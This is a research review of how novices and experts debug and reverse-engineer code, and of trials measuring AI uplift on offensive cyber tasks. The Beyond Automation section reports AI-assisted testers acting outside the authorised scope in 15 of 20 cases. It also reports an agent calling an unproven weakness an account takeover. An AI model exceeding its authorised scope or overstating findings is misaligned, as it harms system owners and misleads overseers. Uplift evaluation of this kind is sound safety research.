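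Djengo and Hugin could both search the web, but Djengo noticed what he didn't know and could turn it into a useful question, while Hugin mostly could not. A professional developer in Li and Coblenz's study showed the same ability with a fault that a junior colleague had been unable to fix. The developer recognised the error message as a sign of mismatched software versions, added "compatibility" to the search terms and quickly found a solution online. When an uplift study gives its control group web search, some participants will therefore benefit from it much more than others.

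Failed repairs are routine for professionals too. Li and Coblenz's developers went through an average of 1.65 rounds of fixing and checking per task. In nine of the 17 tasks, they tested a fix and then went back to working out what was wrong. Four tasks remained unsolved when the observation ended. A study therefore can't identify experts by whether their first repair works, at least on faults this hard. A better sign may be whether they return to the evidence after a repair fails.

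### Knowing when the fault is gone

Novices can remove an error message by introducing a fault that doesn't produce one. One program that Gale and Sentance gave their pupils should have printed the words "The volume is" followed by a number, but its last line lacked a closing quotation mark. Fifteen pupils first added the mark in the wrong place, after the variable's name. That removed the error message, but the program would then print the word "volume" instead of the variable's value.

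Such exchanges were common. In 182 attempts, pupils removed another kind of fault in a way that left the program doing the wrong thing, and in 124 of these the final program still did something wrong. The pupils had a description of what each program should do, but the editor did not show whether they had succeeded.

One of Vessey's novices, by contrast, identified the missing line after about 13 and a half minutes, then spent another 25 minutes making sure. According to Vessey, the programmer had found the line without understanding how the program worked, and so could not tell whether the answer was right.

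Vessey's figures for each participant suggest that this was not typical of novices. The other seven spent an average of only about a minute and a quarter between identifying the fault and finishing, compared with just over three minutes for the experts. These times are approximate, because Vessey estimated the moment of discovery from its position in the transcript. But they are not evidence that novices generally take longer to confirm a repair, and some novices may have checked too little. They also had less need to check, because the researcher told them when a repair was wrong.

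In a capture-the-flag challenge, a participant who recovers the hidden text knows that the attempt has worked, so the score reveals little about whether they could have judged success unaided. Measuring that ability requires a task in which a wrong answer can look right.

### Which differences recur

Few studies give novices and experts the same task. Vessey's and Gugerty and Olson's do, and Whalley and colleagues describe another, a think-aloud study in which Yen and colleagues asked third-year students and experts to debug a C program. The students tended to use trial and error when they were unsure how to go on, while the experts were more systematic.

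The best-supported difference is that novices' repairs more often fail or make things worse. Vessey found this when comparing novices with experts, as did Gugerty and Olson. The school pupils, and two of the three students that Whalley and colleagues analysed, also added faults, though those studies had no experts for comparison. The evidence covers four decades, several languages and people of very different ages.

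The evidence that novices settle on an explanation too early is weaker, but it comes from more than one study. Vessey saw this in only four people. Whalley and colleagues cite two other studies in which successful students considered several possible causes instead of pursuing one or two. Those studies compared students with one another, so they show that considering several causes is associated with success among novices, but not how much of the gap between novices and experts it explains.

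Trial and error also recurs, but it is a poor marker of skill on its own. Djengo, the only one of the 13 students to repair every program, sometimes changed code "just in case". One of Li and Coblenz's professionals resorted to trial and error for lack of access to the relevant code. People at any skill level may guess because they lack information.

Other findings each rest on one small sample. Only Vessey measured the number and length of episodes, and the method of sorting participants affected that result. The 25-minute confirmation happened once. The data on how professionals divided their time come from 12 people. Those who streamed their work to an audience switched between stages more than twice as often as those whom the researchers observed directly.

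Comparing the school pupils with the professionals would not fill the gap, because the two groups differed in much more than skill. The pupils had about half an hour to work on five short programs they had never seen, in which the researchers had planted faults. The professionals worked on their own projects, often spent longer than that on a single fault, and could ask colleagues for help.

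## What does AI change for novices and experts in reverse engineering?

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Security specialists do it to analyse malicious software and to find flaws in other people's programs. It is probably the security task most similar to those in the reading and debugging experiments. Researchers have now tested AI on it in a sizeable trial with both novices and experts.

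The code is harder to read than ordinary source code. When a compiler turns a program into machine instructions, it usually discards the comments and the names of variables. A decompiler can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but it has to make up new names. The earlier program for averaging prices might come back like this:

```
v1 = 0
v2 = 0
for v3 in a1:
    v1 = v1 + v3
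    v2 = v2 + 1
v4 = v1 / v2
```

The code still keeps a running total and a counter, so an experienced programmer can see that it computes an average. Someone who relied on the words "total" and "count" has lost the best clue.

### Do the same differences appear in security work?

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience to reopen a program they had recently analysed and repeat their work while sharing their screens. The engineers began with an overview of the program, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran small experiments to test specific hypotheses. They usually went back to scanning based on the results.

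Fifteen of the 16 participants formed hypotheses by noticing similarities with earlier cases. One participant reading an unfamiliar function saw values going from 0 to 51, which suggested a deck of cards. A variable called "hold" then suggested poker, and the participant stopped reading the function. This is how Détienne's schemas work, where filling one slot creates expectations about the others.

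Participants also ran into the limits of memory. One could keep about two operations on a variable in mind and wrote down anything longer. Fourteen participants renamed variables as they worked out what each was for, which condenses several lines of reasoning into one word.

Votipka and colleagues also found that reverse engineering differs from ordinary programming in two ways. People who debug or modify a program usually know roughly where to look, so they need an overview less than reverse engineers do. And because most names were missing, the reverse engineers used clues that ordinary programmers seldom need, such as the typical traces a compiler leaves. But the study included no novices, so it can't show which of these habits novices lack.

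*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 39 novices with 33 experts, using 272 hours of recordings. Each participant analysed two small programs in assembly language, which lists the machine's instructions one by one. They had no decompiler and could not run the programs. The screen showed one block of instructions at a time and blurred the rest, so the researchers knew what each person was reading.

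| Both programs together (155 blocks) | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Average number of visits to a block | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks the median person never opened | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Typical length of the first look at a block | 1.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Typical total time on a block | 16.3 seconds | 73.4 seconds |

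Dividing the time by the number of visits gives about four seconds per visit for experts and nearly five for novices. The novices therefore took longer mainly because they returned more often, much as Vessey's novices did.

This comparison also has a weakness similar to Vessey's. Mantovani and colleagues sorted people partly by how long they took, and counted everyone who needed more than 172 minutes as a novice. This sorting creates part of the gap in speed and part of the gap in visits. The share of blocks that people dismissed at a glance is better evidence, because someone slow overall could still discard many blocks quickly. It suggests that experts recognise which code they can ignore.

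Gaps in knowledge also slowed novices down. Several novices, but not experts, spent a lot of time on 20 blocks, 16 of which had fewer than six instructions. Many contained unusual instructions or worked with data structures in memory. Novices took 4.8 times as long as experts on a function that only checked whether the input consisted of numbers, compared with 3.6 times as long on the whole program. Mantovani and colleagues think experts recognised the function because they see such checks all the time.

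The differences in stored knowledge seem to carry over to reverse engineering. There is less evidence about error recovery. The results include only the 72 people who completed both tasks, out of 95 who responded to the invitation, so they leave out anyone who got stuck and never finished.

### A trial with novices and experts

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of AI with 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant analysed the same two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers randomised both the order of the programs and which one came with AI. The participants worked for 109 hours in total.

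Participants classed themselves as novices or experts, and the researchers checked those labels against performance. Even the novices had two years' experience of reverse engineering on average, while the experts had six. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already used AI for this kind of work.

One program was a small server and the other a file manager. Each had 26 functions and somewhat more than 400 lines of source code, though participants saw only the decompiled version. They had to explain in writing how someone could get the program to reveal a hidden piece of text. Unlike in an ordinary capture-the-flag challenge, they did not have to recover the text.

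Everyone worked on a virtual computer in the browser, with the professional decompiler IDA Pro, a text editor and a web browser. In the AI condition, a participant could right-click on a function and ask a model to do any of six things:

- summarise the function
- say whether it was a known algorithm
- suggest a name for it
- suggest names for its variables
- look for security flaws
- explain a function from a standard library.

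There was also a chat box for other questions. Participants chose from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8, giving up to seven points for identifying particular features of the program and one for a completely correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the individual points. The understanding rate is the score divided by the number of minutes the participant spent.

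This rate depends on speed as well as understanding. Someone who earns two points in 20 minutes has a higher rate (0.10) than someone who earns seven in 100 minutes (0.07), despite understanding much less. Participants chose when to stop, so the measure could favour people who gave up early.

### How much did AI help?

Novices' average understanding rate was 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, or a little over two points an hour compared with about four. Basque and colleagues report a rise of about 98%, which is larger than the increase calculated from the rounded rates. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 100.

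The effect size that Basque and colleagues report implies that a randomly chosen novice session with AI would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen novice session without it only about 69% of the time. Experts improved slightly with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the check on people's self-reported skill, the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06 instead of 0.04. If 0.06 were right, the rise to 0.07 with AI would be about a sixth. But 0.06 is most likely the rate for sessions with and without AI combined, because it lies between 0.04 and 0.07, and the scores in the same check, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match the averages for all sessions.

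If those scores came only from sessions without AI, AI cannot have changed either group's average score, and the novices must have gained only in speed. The paper does not give separate scores for sessions with AI, so it is unclear how much novices gained in understanding and how much only in speed. The difference matters for an uplift study because finishing sooner helps people who would have succeeded anyway, while understanding more could let someone finish who otherwise would not.

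It is also unclear whether the score measures participants' own understanding, because they could write their explanations on the same virtual computer that gave them AI, and so could repeat a model's answers. One expert did not want novices to use the tool for fear that they would analyse many programs "without actually understanding what's going on". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a design that addresses this problem, in which participants first write code with or without AI and later answer questions about it without outside help. For a study of misuse, though, it may not matter whether users understand the program, as long as they can act on the model's answer.

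### Recognising standard code

AI was most useful where an expert would rely on a stored pattern. Across the two programs, 13 functions implemented standard algorithms, such as methods of sorting or encoding data. The models gave 85% of these functions a suitable name, compared with 66% for people. Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, presumably a misprint. The models suitably named 57% of the other 37 functions and people 65%, but this difference was not significant.

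The time experts spent on individual functions shows a similar split. It differed significantly between sessions with and without AI for six functions. Four were standard algorithms, which experts worked through roughly 2.4 times as fast with AI. Experts with AI took more than three times as long on the other two, which contained code written only for that program.

Basque and colleagues think experts spent the time they had saved on the code that needed more thought, which would explain why the experts' overall rate barely changed. But the time logs are also consistent with the AI's accounts of the custom code being poor and taking time to check.

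These results support the guess that a chatbot could recognise a standard algorithm that its user does not. The novices in Fix and colleagues' study often could not name such patterns, but novices with AI in this trial could ask about the function they were looking at. One novice was amazed at how quickly a model identified two standard algorithms, and said this left more time for the interesting parts.

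However, the scoring may have exaggerated this benefit. Across both programs, five of the 14 points for particular features were for naming a standard algorithm. A program with more custom code, or a scoring scheme that gave less weight to names, might have produced a smaller gain for novices. The detailed timing results come from experts, so they are only indirect evidence of what helped the novices.

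AI helped less with understanding how the parts of a particular program fit together, the other kind of knowledge that novices lacked in Fix and colleagues' study. This may be partly because the tool's six right-click features dealt with one function at a time, and the user had to choose the function. Participants still had to decide which code to ignore, one of the clearest differences between experts and novices in Mantovani and colleagues' study.

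Basque and colleagues also conclude that the models did worse on long functions, but their evidence is indirect. The ten participants who had the highest understanding rates with AI asked about long functions roughly half as often as the ten who had the lowest. This measures how often people asked for help, not how good the answers were. Participants who understood long functions by themselves would also have had less reason to ask.

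### Names that people write themselves

When people used AI, the code ended up with many more names, comments and other annotations. The average rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. If novices lacked only these labels, the increase should have improved their understanding considerably.

People who made more annotations by hand tended to have higher understanding scores, but the number of AI-made annotations showed no such association. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is part of understanding, because it forces a person to commit to an idea of what the code does. A person can skip that step when a model supplies the name.

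A label helps with chunking if it stands for something the reader already understands. A novice who reads the word "average" in a comment may not understand the concept it stands for.

Causation could equally run the other way, since people who understand a program better will find it easier to name its parts. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some participants to write their own names and giving others the same names ready-made. Mantovani and colleagues found no significant link between renaming and performance, which is another reason for caution, though their programs were smaller.

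Participants asked for a summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves 154 times. Those who did this more often tended to have higher understanding rates. The summary may have given them an idea to check against the code, or people who were doing well may have been quicker to name things.

### Asking for help

Some novice debuggers in earlier studies could not turn their confusion into a useful question. This trial largely removed that difficulty. Only 75 of the 1,517 requests to the AI went through the chat box. The rest used prompts the researchers had written, so participants only had to choose a function and a feature. A novice with an ordinary chatbot would have to write the questions, and might gain less.

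The ten best performers with AI made 29 total requests on average and the ten worst made 37, which was not a significant difference. But the best made 1.7 requests per function they asked about, compared with 3.4 for the worst. Participants who made all their requests about a function on their first visit also did better, with an average rate of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for everyone.

Basque and colleagues infer that AI helps most at the start and that asking repeatedly brings less and less benefit. The worst performers may have resembled Perkins's "movers", who keep trying things without stopping to think. But people also revisit a function more often and ask more questions about it when they find it hard. To show that early use is better, researchers would have to randomly assign when participants could use AI.

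Previous experience using AI for reverse engineering made no measurable difference to performance. Users with more of this experience asked the AI less often, about 20 times per program compared with 35 for those with less, but did not understand the programs any better.

### False leads

Three participants described a security flaw that did not exist. In each case, the AI had suggested the flaw when the participant asked it to look for flaws. These participants spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved.

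Some of Vessey's novices had the same trouble with their own guesses. AI can supply a wrong hypothesis, and a confident explanation may make that hypothesis harder to give up. Three cases are too few to show whether novices are more easily misled than experts. Experts also complained about false alarms, and at least one novice decided searching without the feature was better.

Participants who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to have lower understanding scores. The feature may have misled them, or they may have turned to it because they were already stuck. Participants used it only 34 times in total, so this correlation depends on a small number of people.

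AI did not increase the number of mistakes overall. Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one false statement about a program, ten from sessions with AI and ten from sessions without. EURECOM, a French research institute where one of the researchers works, reports in its summary of the research that AI suggestions led people to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. That seems to be an error, because the roughly 20% of explanations that contained a false statement include the ten from sessions without AI.

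### Did novices catch up with experts?

Basque and colleagues write that novices with AI matched experts. They base this on finding no statistically significant difference in understanding rate between novices with AI and experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

*REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI model that adds comments to assembly code. In a study of 43 people, 53% solved the task with the model's help and 31% without it. The 22-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.189), but this does not show that the two groups did equally well. A study can miss a real difference that is too small for it to detect, or even a large one if the results vary too much.

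Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to show that one group is about as good as another. They choose the largest shortfall that wouldn't matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare AI agents with the ten best people on each of Basque and colleagues' two programs, with the limit set at one point out of seven.

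On the file manager, a group of three agents scored 0.43 points lower than the best people. The data ruled out a shortfall of more than 0.92 points, so the agents passed. On the server, they scored 1.5 points lower, and the data did not rule out a shortfall of up to 2.21 points, so they failed. An ordinary test would have shown only whether the scores differed.

Basque and colleagues did not run such a test on the novices or give a confidence interval for the remaining gap. Their results do show that the two groups still differed. Nine of the ten people with the lowest understanding rates with AI were novices. If being a novice no longer mattered, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 100 times.

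The ten best performers with AI were five novices and five experts. AI seems to have allowed some novices to work as fast as the best experts, while others remained far behind. The top ten had an average rate of 0.17 and the bottom ten 0.02. If the novices in each group performed at about their group's average, the five in the top ten account for about half of the combined rate of all 24 novices. An average can hide this split, and researchers studying dangerous skills would need to know about it, because the few who gain most may matter more than the typical user.

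It is also uncertain whether AI had a skill-levelling effect, meaning that novices gained more than experts. The novices' gain was statistically significant and the experts' was not, but two similar gains can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Basque and colleagues do not report a test that directly compares the sizes of the two gains. Percentages also exaggerate the contrast, since the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of the novices' lower starting rate.

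In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people judged decompiled code that AI had made more readable. The least experienced found it most helpful, and the professionals gave it lower ratings. This adds only slightly to the case for skill-levelling, because the study was small and measured opinions rather than performance.

Basque and colleagues make the same mistake when they treat the two programs as equally difficult, partly because scores without AI did not differ significantly. Over all sessions, both novices and experts scored more than a point higher on the server. They also write that 43 of the 48 participants agreed that the programs were similarly difficult, but their table of responses shows only 31. Random assignment prevents a difference in difficulty from favouring AI on average. In a group of 24, though, somewhat more novices could by chance have had AI on the easier program, which would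 have made AI look more helpful.

### Older models and programs that never ran

Participants used models that were current in 2024, and newer ones are much better at this task. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to agents, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each passed the non-inferiority test on both. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. The programs had been public for some time, so the models may have seen them in training.

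The limits that Basque and colleagues found, especially on custom code, may therefore no longer apply. If a newer model can explain a whole program, novices might gain far more than they did in that trial, and experts might gain too. Doria and colleagues tested agents without human users, so their results do not show how much people would gain.

Another limit came from the study's rules, which allowed participants only to read the programs. Basque and colleagues excluded one person for running one. In practice, 13 of the 16 experienced reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed tested their hypotheses by running the program under conditions they chose. The participants in Basque and colleagues' study who believed in flaws that did not exist could not check their beliefs this way.

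The trial therefore covers only part of debugging. Participants could form hypotheses and look for evidence in the code, but they could not try something, see it fail and work out why. They also got no sign that their final answer was right, whereas in a capture-the-flag challenge, recovering the text confirms the answer. Novices became faster at reading code with AI, but this finding may not extend to recovering from errors.

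Letting people run the programs could widen or narrow the gap. Experts might benefit more, because they know which experiment would settle a question. But setting up the tools can be an obstacle. One of Votipka and colleagues' participants, who had four years' experience, kept to reading the code because switching to running it felt "a little daunting". A novice might well stop at the same point, and AI could help with the setup.

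## What did trials of AI help with offensive tasks find?

Explaining what a program does is only one part of an attack. An attacker also has to set up tools, run them on a live system, work out why they failed and use each success to reach the next step. Two recent randomised trials gave people this kind of work. Chatbots gave people with limited experience little reliable uplift, while an AI agent more than doubled the output of experienced testers.

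In an earlier study, from 2024, Meta asked 62 employees to attempt one hacking exercise with only the internet, then a similar one with the internet and its Llama 3 model. It found no statistically significant uplift.

### Few people finished an attack chain

Aguirre and colleagues ran the first trial at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026, for the UK AI Security Institute. Their 157 participants worked on network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The tasks included three complete attack chains. Half the participants worked without AI, and the other half could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

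The institute wanted to know about less skilled attackers, so RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, both below expert level. According to Sperisen and colleagues, some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, the models worked as chatbots, and participants had eight hours.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in finishing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
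| Speed of finishers with AI, relative to finishers without it | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Estimates of uplift in chain completion were generally not statistically significant, nor was the novices' gain in speed.

An 18-point uplift would matter a great deal if real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If the tiers were equal in size, each would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. If 20% of the novices finished without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to +38 points. The 13-point gap between the two tiers is even less certain, because it combines the errors of both estimates.

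The harder chains provide little evidence about small effects, because a task that nearly everyone fails can't distinguish the groups. But they are evidence against a large effect, since the chatbots of 2025 did not enable these participants to complete a difficult attack.

The easiest chain may instead have been too easy. If most technical participants could finish it without AI, they had little room to improve, and their gain of 5 points would be small because the task was easy, not because AI was less useful to them.

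The speed figures can mislead because they leave out everyone who failed. Suppose two of ten people finish without AI, after three and five hours. With AI, the same two finish after two and four hours, and two more finish after six and eight. Nobody has done worse, yet the average time among finishers has risen from four hours to five. This bias tends to hide a gain in speed, so it doesn't explain why RAND's AI users finished sooner, but it will matter for other results.

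Models also refused some requests, which slowed participants down.

### Help in getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation that got them started. They contrast it with execution uplift, a boost spread across all the steps.

Onboarding uplift and execution uplift can produce about the same number of finishers. Suppose a chain has three questions, people stop at the first one they can't answer, and without AI half of those who reach a question answer it. If onboarding uplift raises the success rate on the first question to 80% and changes nothing else, 20% of people finish the chain. If execution uplift raises the rate on every question to 60%, about 22% finish.

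| Share of all participants who answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| With onboarding uplift | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| With execution uplift | 60% | 36% | 21.6% |

Onboarding uplift shrinks from 30 points on the first question to 7.5 on the last, while execution uplift stays around 10 points. The novices' results look more like onboarding uplift.

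But the early gains may have come from the type of question rather than from AI getting people started. The first questions in a chain may call for common knowledge about standard tools, which suits a chatbot, while later questions depend on what someone has found on one particular system. Basque and colleagues saw a similar split in reverse engineering, where models were good at naming standard algorithms but no better than people at naming custom code. If so, the chatbots were helping with execution from the start, but only on the kind of step they handled well, and putting an equally standard step at the end of the chain would produce a late gain.

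Motivation is harder to deal with. Participants knew whether they had AI, so some without it may have felt disadvantaged and given up early. That would produce a gap on the first questions even if nobody had learned anything from the chatbots. AI users may also have kept going because they got an answer every time they asked. In Perkins's terms, a chatbot could turn a "stopper" into a "mover" without making that person any better at recovering from errors.

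RAND's definition of onboarding includes motivation, so this doesn't contradict its account. But volunteers in a trial can quit freely, whereas someone outside it who is determined to break into a system may not need encouragement, and would then gain less from AI than the volunteers did. For a curious person who would otherwise lose interest after an hour, encouragement could be AI's main contribution. Aguirre and colleagues evidently take this possibility seriously, since they advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

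Later gains are also statistically hard to detect. In the example above, only about five of 39 people without AI would answer the third question, so a trial could miss a worthwhile change on the last question even if it detected a large one on the first.

### Larger gains with an agent

The second trial used a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, grouped 40 people into pairs with similar experience of such tests. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the agent Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model.

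Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same purpose-built network. Participants could attack its outer zone directly, but had to break into it before they could reach the internal zones. They reported every weakness they could demonstrate, rather than looking for a single flag, and security experts gave each valid finding one to eight points for severity.

| | With the agent (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) |
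|---|---|---|
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Median number of valid findings | 14 | 2 |
| People with a finding in the internal zones | 13 | 3 |
| People who acted outside the authorised scope | 15 | 2 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. In the AI group, 65% reached the internal zones, the closest outcome here to completing an attack chain, compared with 15% of the control group. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for that 50-point difference is roughly 24 to 76 points. Even the lower end is above RAND's estimate for novices.

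It is hard to say why the two trials' results differ so much, because several things changed at once. Yu and colleagues gave people a newer model and an agent instead of a chatbot, and their participants had more experience. Their scoring also rewarded partial progress, though that can't explain why more people reached the internal zones.

The size of the uplift may also depend on this particular network. Twelve of the 13 AI users who got inside went through the same weak point. Two of the three control participants who got inside used another route, on which no AI user succeeded. If the network had lacked the weak point that the model tended to find, the uplift might have been much smaller.

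Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once by itself. It scored 76 points, more than the AI group's average of 66, but found nothing in the internal zones. They take this as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either alone, but one run is weak evidence for that. Seven of the 20 people with the agent didn't get inside either, so even if the people had contributed nothing, a single run would have failed to get inside about a third of the time.

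The recordings are better evidence that people mattered. In two cases the agent reported that it had run out of options. One participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually found a way forward. The other accepted the agent's assessment and stopped. A third participant knew from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to find out why. The agent then changed its approach and succeeded.

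These decisions about error recovery resemble the ones that separated Vessey's experts from her novices. The agent on its own kept working on one target, much like a novice who sticks with an early hypothesis. A participant whose agent had stalled on that target sent it to another, and it gained access from there. Yu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't show how often such decisions changed the outcome. People stepped in 1,131 times. Nearly half of these interventions were instructions about what to do next, and only 40 involved pointing out a mistake.

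The experts also rejected a larger share of the AI group's reported findings (about 26%) than of the control group's (roughly 19%). Some rejected findings lacked evidence, while others repeated a result in another form. One agent described a suspected weakness as a way to take over accounts, although nobody had shown that it worked. A capture-the-flag challenge would not measure such mistakes, because false claims don't affect the score.

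None of the participants was a true novice. Yu and colleagues sorted people into four levels of experience. Only one pair came from the lowest level, and even that level required practical work on a penetration test. The trial shows that people who already know the work can gain a lot from AI help, but it doesn't show whether beginners would gain more or less.

### Do weaker or stronger attackers gain more?

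RAND's estimates lean towards skill-levelling, with novices gaining more than technical participants. Results from NeuroGrid, a contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025, seem to point partly the other way. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. All the teams had 72 hours for the same 36 challenges.

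| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams, relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The strongest teams had the largest advantage in speed and the smallest in the number of challenges solved. Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable, while it helps weaker teams solve challenges they otherwise could not.

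However, teams chose which side to enter, and connecting an agent to the contest takes some skill and commitment, so casual entrants were probably less likely to join the AI side. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. Much of the overall gap therefore comes from teams that solved none, some of which may have barely tried.

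A later contest shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 competition for businesses had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. It warns that this does not prove that agents caused the better results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says that the people who brought help were those who needed it least.

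The tiers are a bigger problem for judging whether AI levels skill. Hack The Box sorted teams by their final rank in NeuroGrid, then labelled the tiers "early career", "mid career" and "elite". But final rank partly reflects how well a team's AI worked, so it isn't a reliable measure of how skilled the people were beforehand.

In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), the fifth-placed AI entrant, describes recovering 38 of 45 flags without solving any challenge by hand. 0ca started the agents, watched for them to stop and prompted them to try something else. A free model solved the first eight challenges, and stronger models solved most of the others. 0ca thought using the best models sooner would have improved the result. A place in the top 5% may therefore reflect a team's budget and choice of model as much as its knowledge of security.

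AI's advantage in solve rate, measured as a ratio, also shrinks towards the top because no team could solve more than 36 challenges. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

The choice of measure similarly affects how AI's advantage appears to change with difficulty. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios. It reports that AI's advantage grew with difficulty up to the medium level, where it peaked at 3.9 times. In percentage points, however, the gap shrank from the very easy challenges to the easy ones. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 points. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 14.2 points.

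The speed figures cover only teams that solved a challenge, just as RAND's covered only people who finished. In its press release, Hack The Box says that the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. They could also have been slower on average because AI helped weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, but slowly.

It is not even clear whether AI teams were faster or slower overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average, but they were 43% faster by Hack The Box's medians. Both could be right if a few AI teams took a very long time.

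Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the findings. It trains security staff and tests AI agents, and it advises companies in its report to train their staff to direct AI. The report includes no confidence intervals. Its counts of teams and solved challenges are useful, but its claims about careers go well beyond what those counts support.

NeuroGrid and the RAND trial don't really conflict. Both suggest relatively larger gains in success rates for the lower group, meaning novices in the RAND trial and lower-scoring teams in NeuroGrid. Their speed results point in opposite directions, but RAND compared people with different backgrounds, while Hack The Box compared teams with different results. Novices could gain more from a chatbot than technical users do even if the winners of a contest for agents are extremely fast. Neither source is strong enough to establish or rule out skill-levelling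 in offensive tasks.

The relevant skill could also be the ability to use AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, at a 24-hour university contest. Among those with little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI, 64% reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those with little of either solved at most one challenge.

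These figures are rough, because they imply at least 24 people with little security knowledge, while the paper's table of participants lists 22. Everyone could use AI, so there was no control group. Tang and colleagues also measured experience with AI by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with it, so people who scored highly had shown that they could solve such challenges, however they rated their own security knowledge.

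In the records of what people asked, participants most often pasted in the whole challenge and told the AI to solve it. When that failed, those on the lowest-scoring teams commonly repeated the request without adding anything new. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for all tasks by people with little AI experience.

One participant with no security background took another approach, asking the AI to explain unfamiliar ideas and using the answers in the next request. This person solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners, but still said that the greatest difficulty was not knowing what to ask. Hugin, the weakest of the three student debuggers whom Whalley and colleagues followed closely, also did not know what to search for on the web.

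Evidence from real misuse suggests that less skilled people are now getting further with cyberattacks. Anthropic analysed people who used its models for cyber operations and found that working across a whole attack chain was no longer limited to the most technically skilled. The share of these users it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. These records show what people tried to do with AI, but not what they would have managed without it. They also cover only people who chose to use AI, so they can't show whether novices gained more than experts.

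## Who should count as a novice or an expert?

Whether AI helps novices more than experts depends partly on how researchers define a novice. Basque and colleagues' novices had an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering, and nobody in Yu and colleagues' trial was a beginner. Many of these people would count as experts compared with first-year students.

### Two ways to sort the same programmers

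In the debugging study that used a faulty sales report, Vessey classified the same 16 professional programmers as experts or novices in two ways. First, their managers picked eight experts and eight novices, judging mainly by how long each person had held a programming job. Vessey then reclassified them by how smoothly they had worked during the task.

The two methods agreed on only 10 of the 16 people. That is barely better than chance, since two unrelated ways of splitting 16 people in half would agree on 8 on average, and on 10 or more about one time in three.

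| | Managers' labels | Labels from observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average debugging time | 20 min 24 s | 15 min 40 s |
| Novices' average debugging time | 23 min 19 s | 28 min 3 s |
| Gap | 2 min 55 s | 12 min 23 s |
| Variation in time explained by the labels and the level of the bug | 36.1% | 73.7% |

The same sessions therefore show a gap of either three or twelve minutes. The managers classed the fastest programmer, who took 8 minutes 40 seconds and had two weeks' professional experience, as a novice. They classed the slowest, who took 38 minutes 44 seconds, as an expert.

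The percentages in the last row overstate what the labels explain, because they include the effect of where the missing line was and allow for how fast people talked. Vessey lists each person's time, so the effects can be roughly separated. By themselves, the managers' labels account for about 2% of the variation, the behavioural labels for about 44% and the position of the missing line for about 24%.

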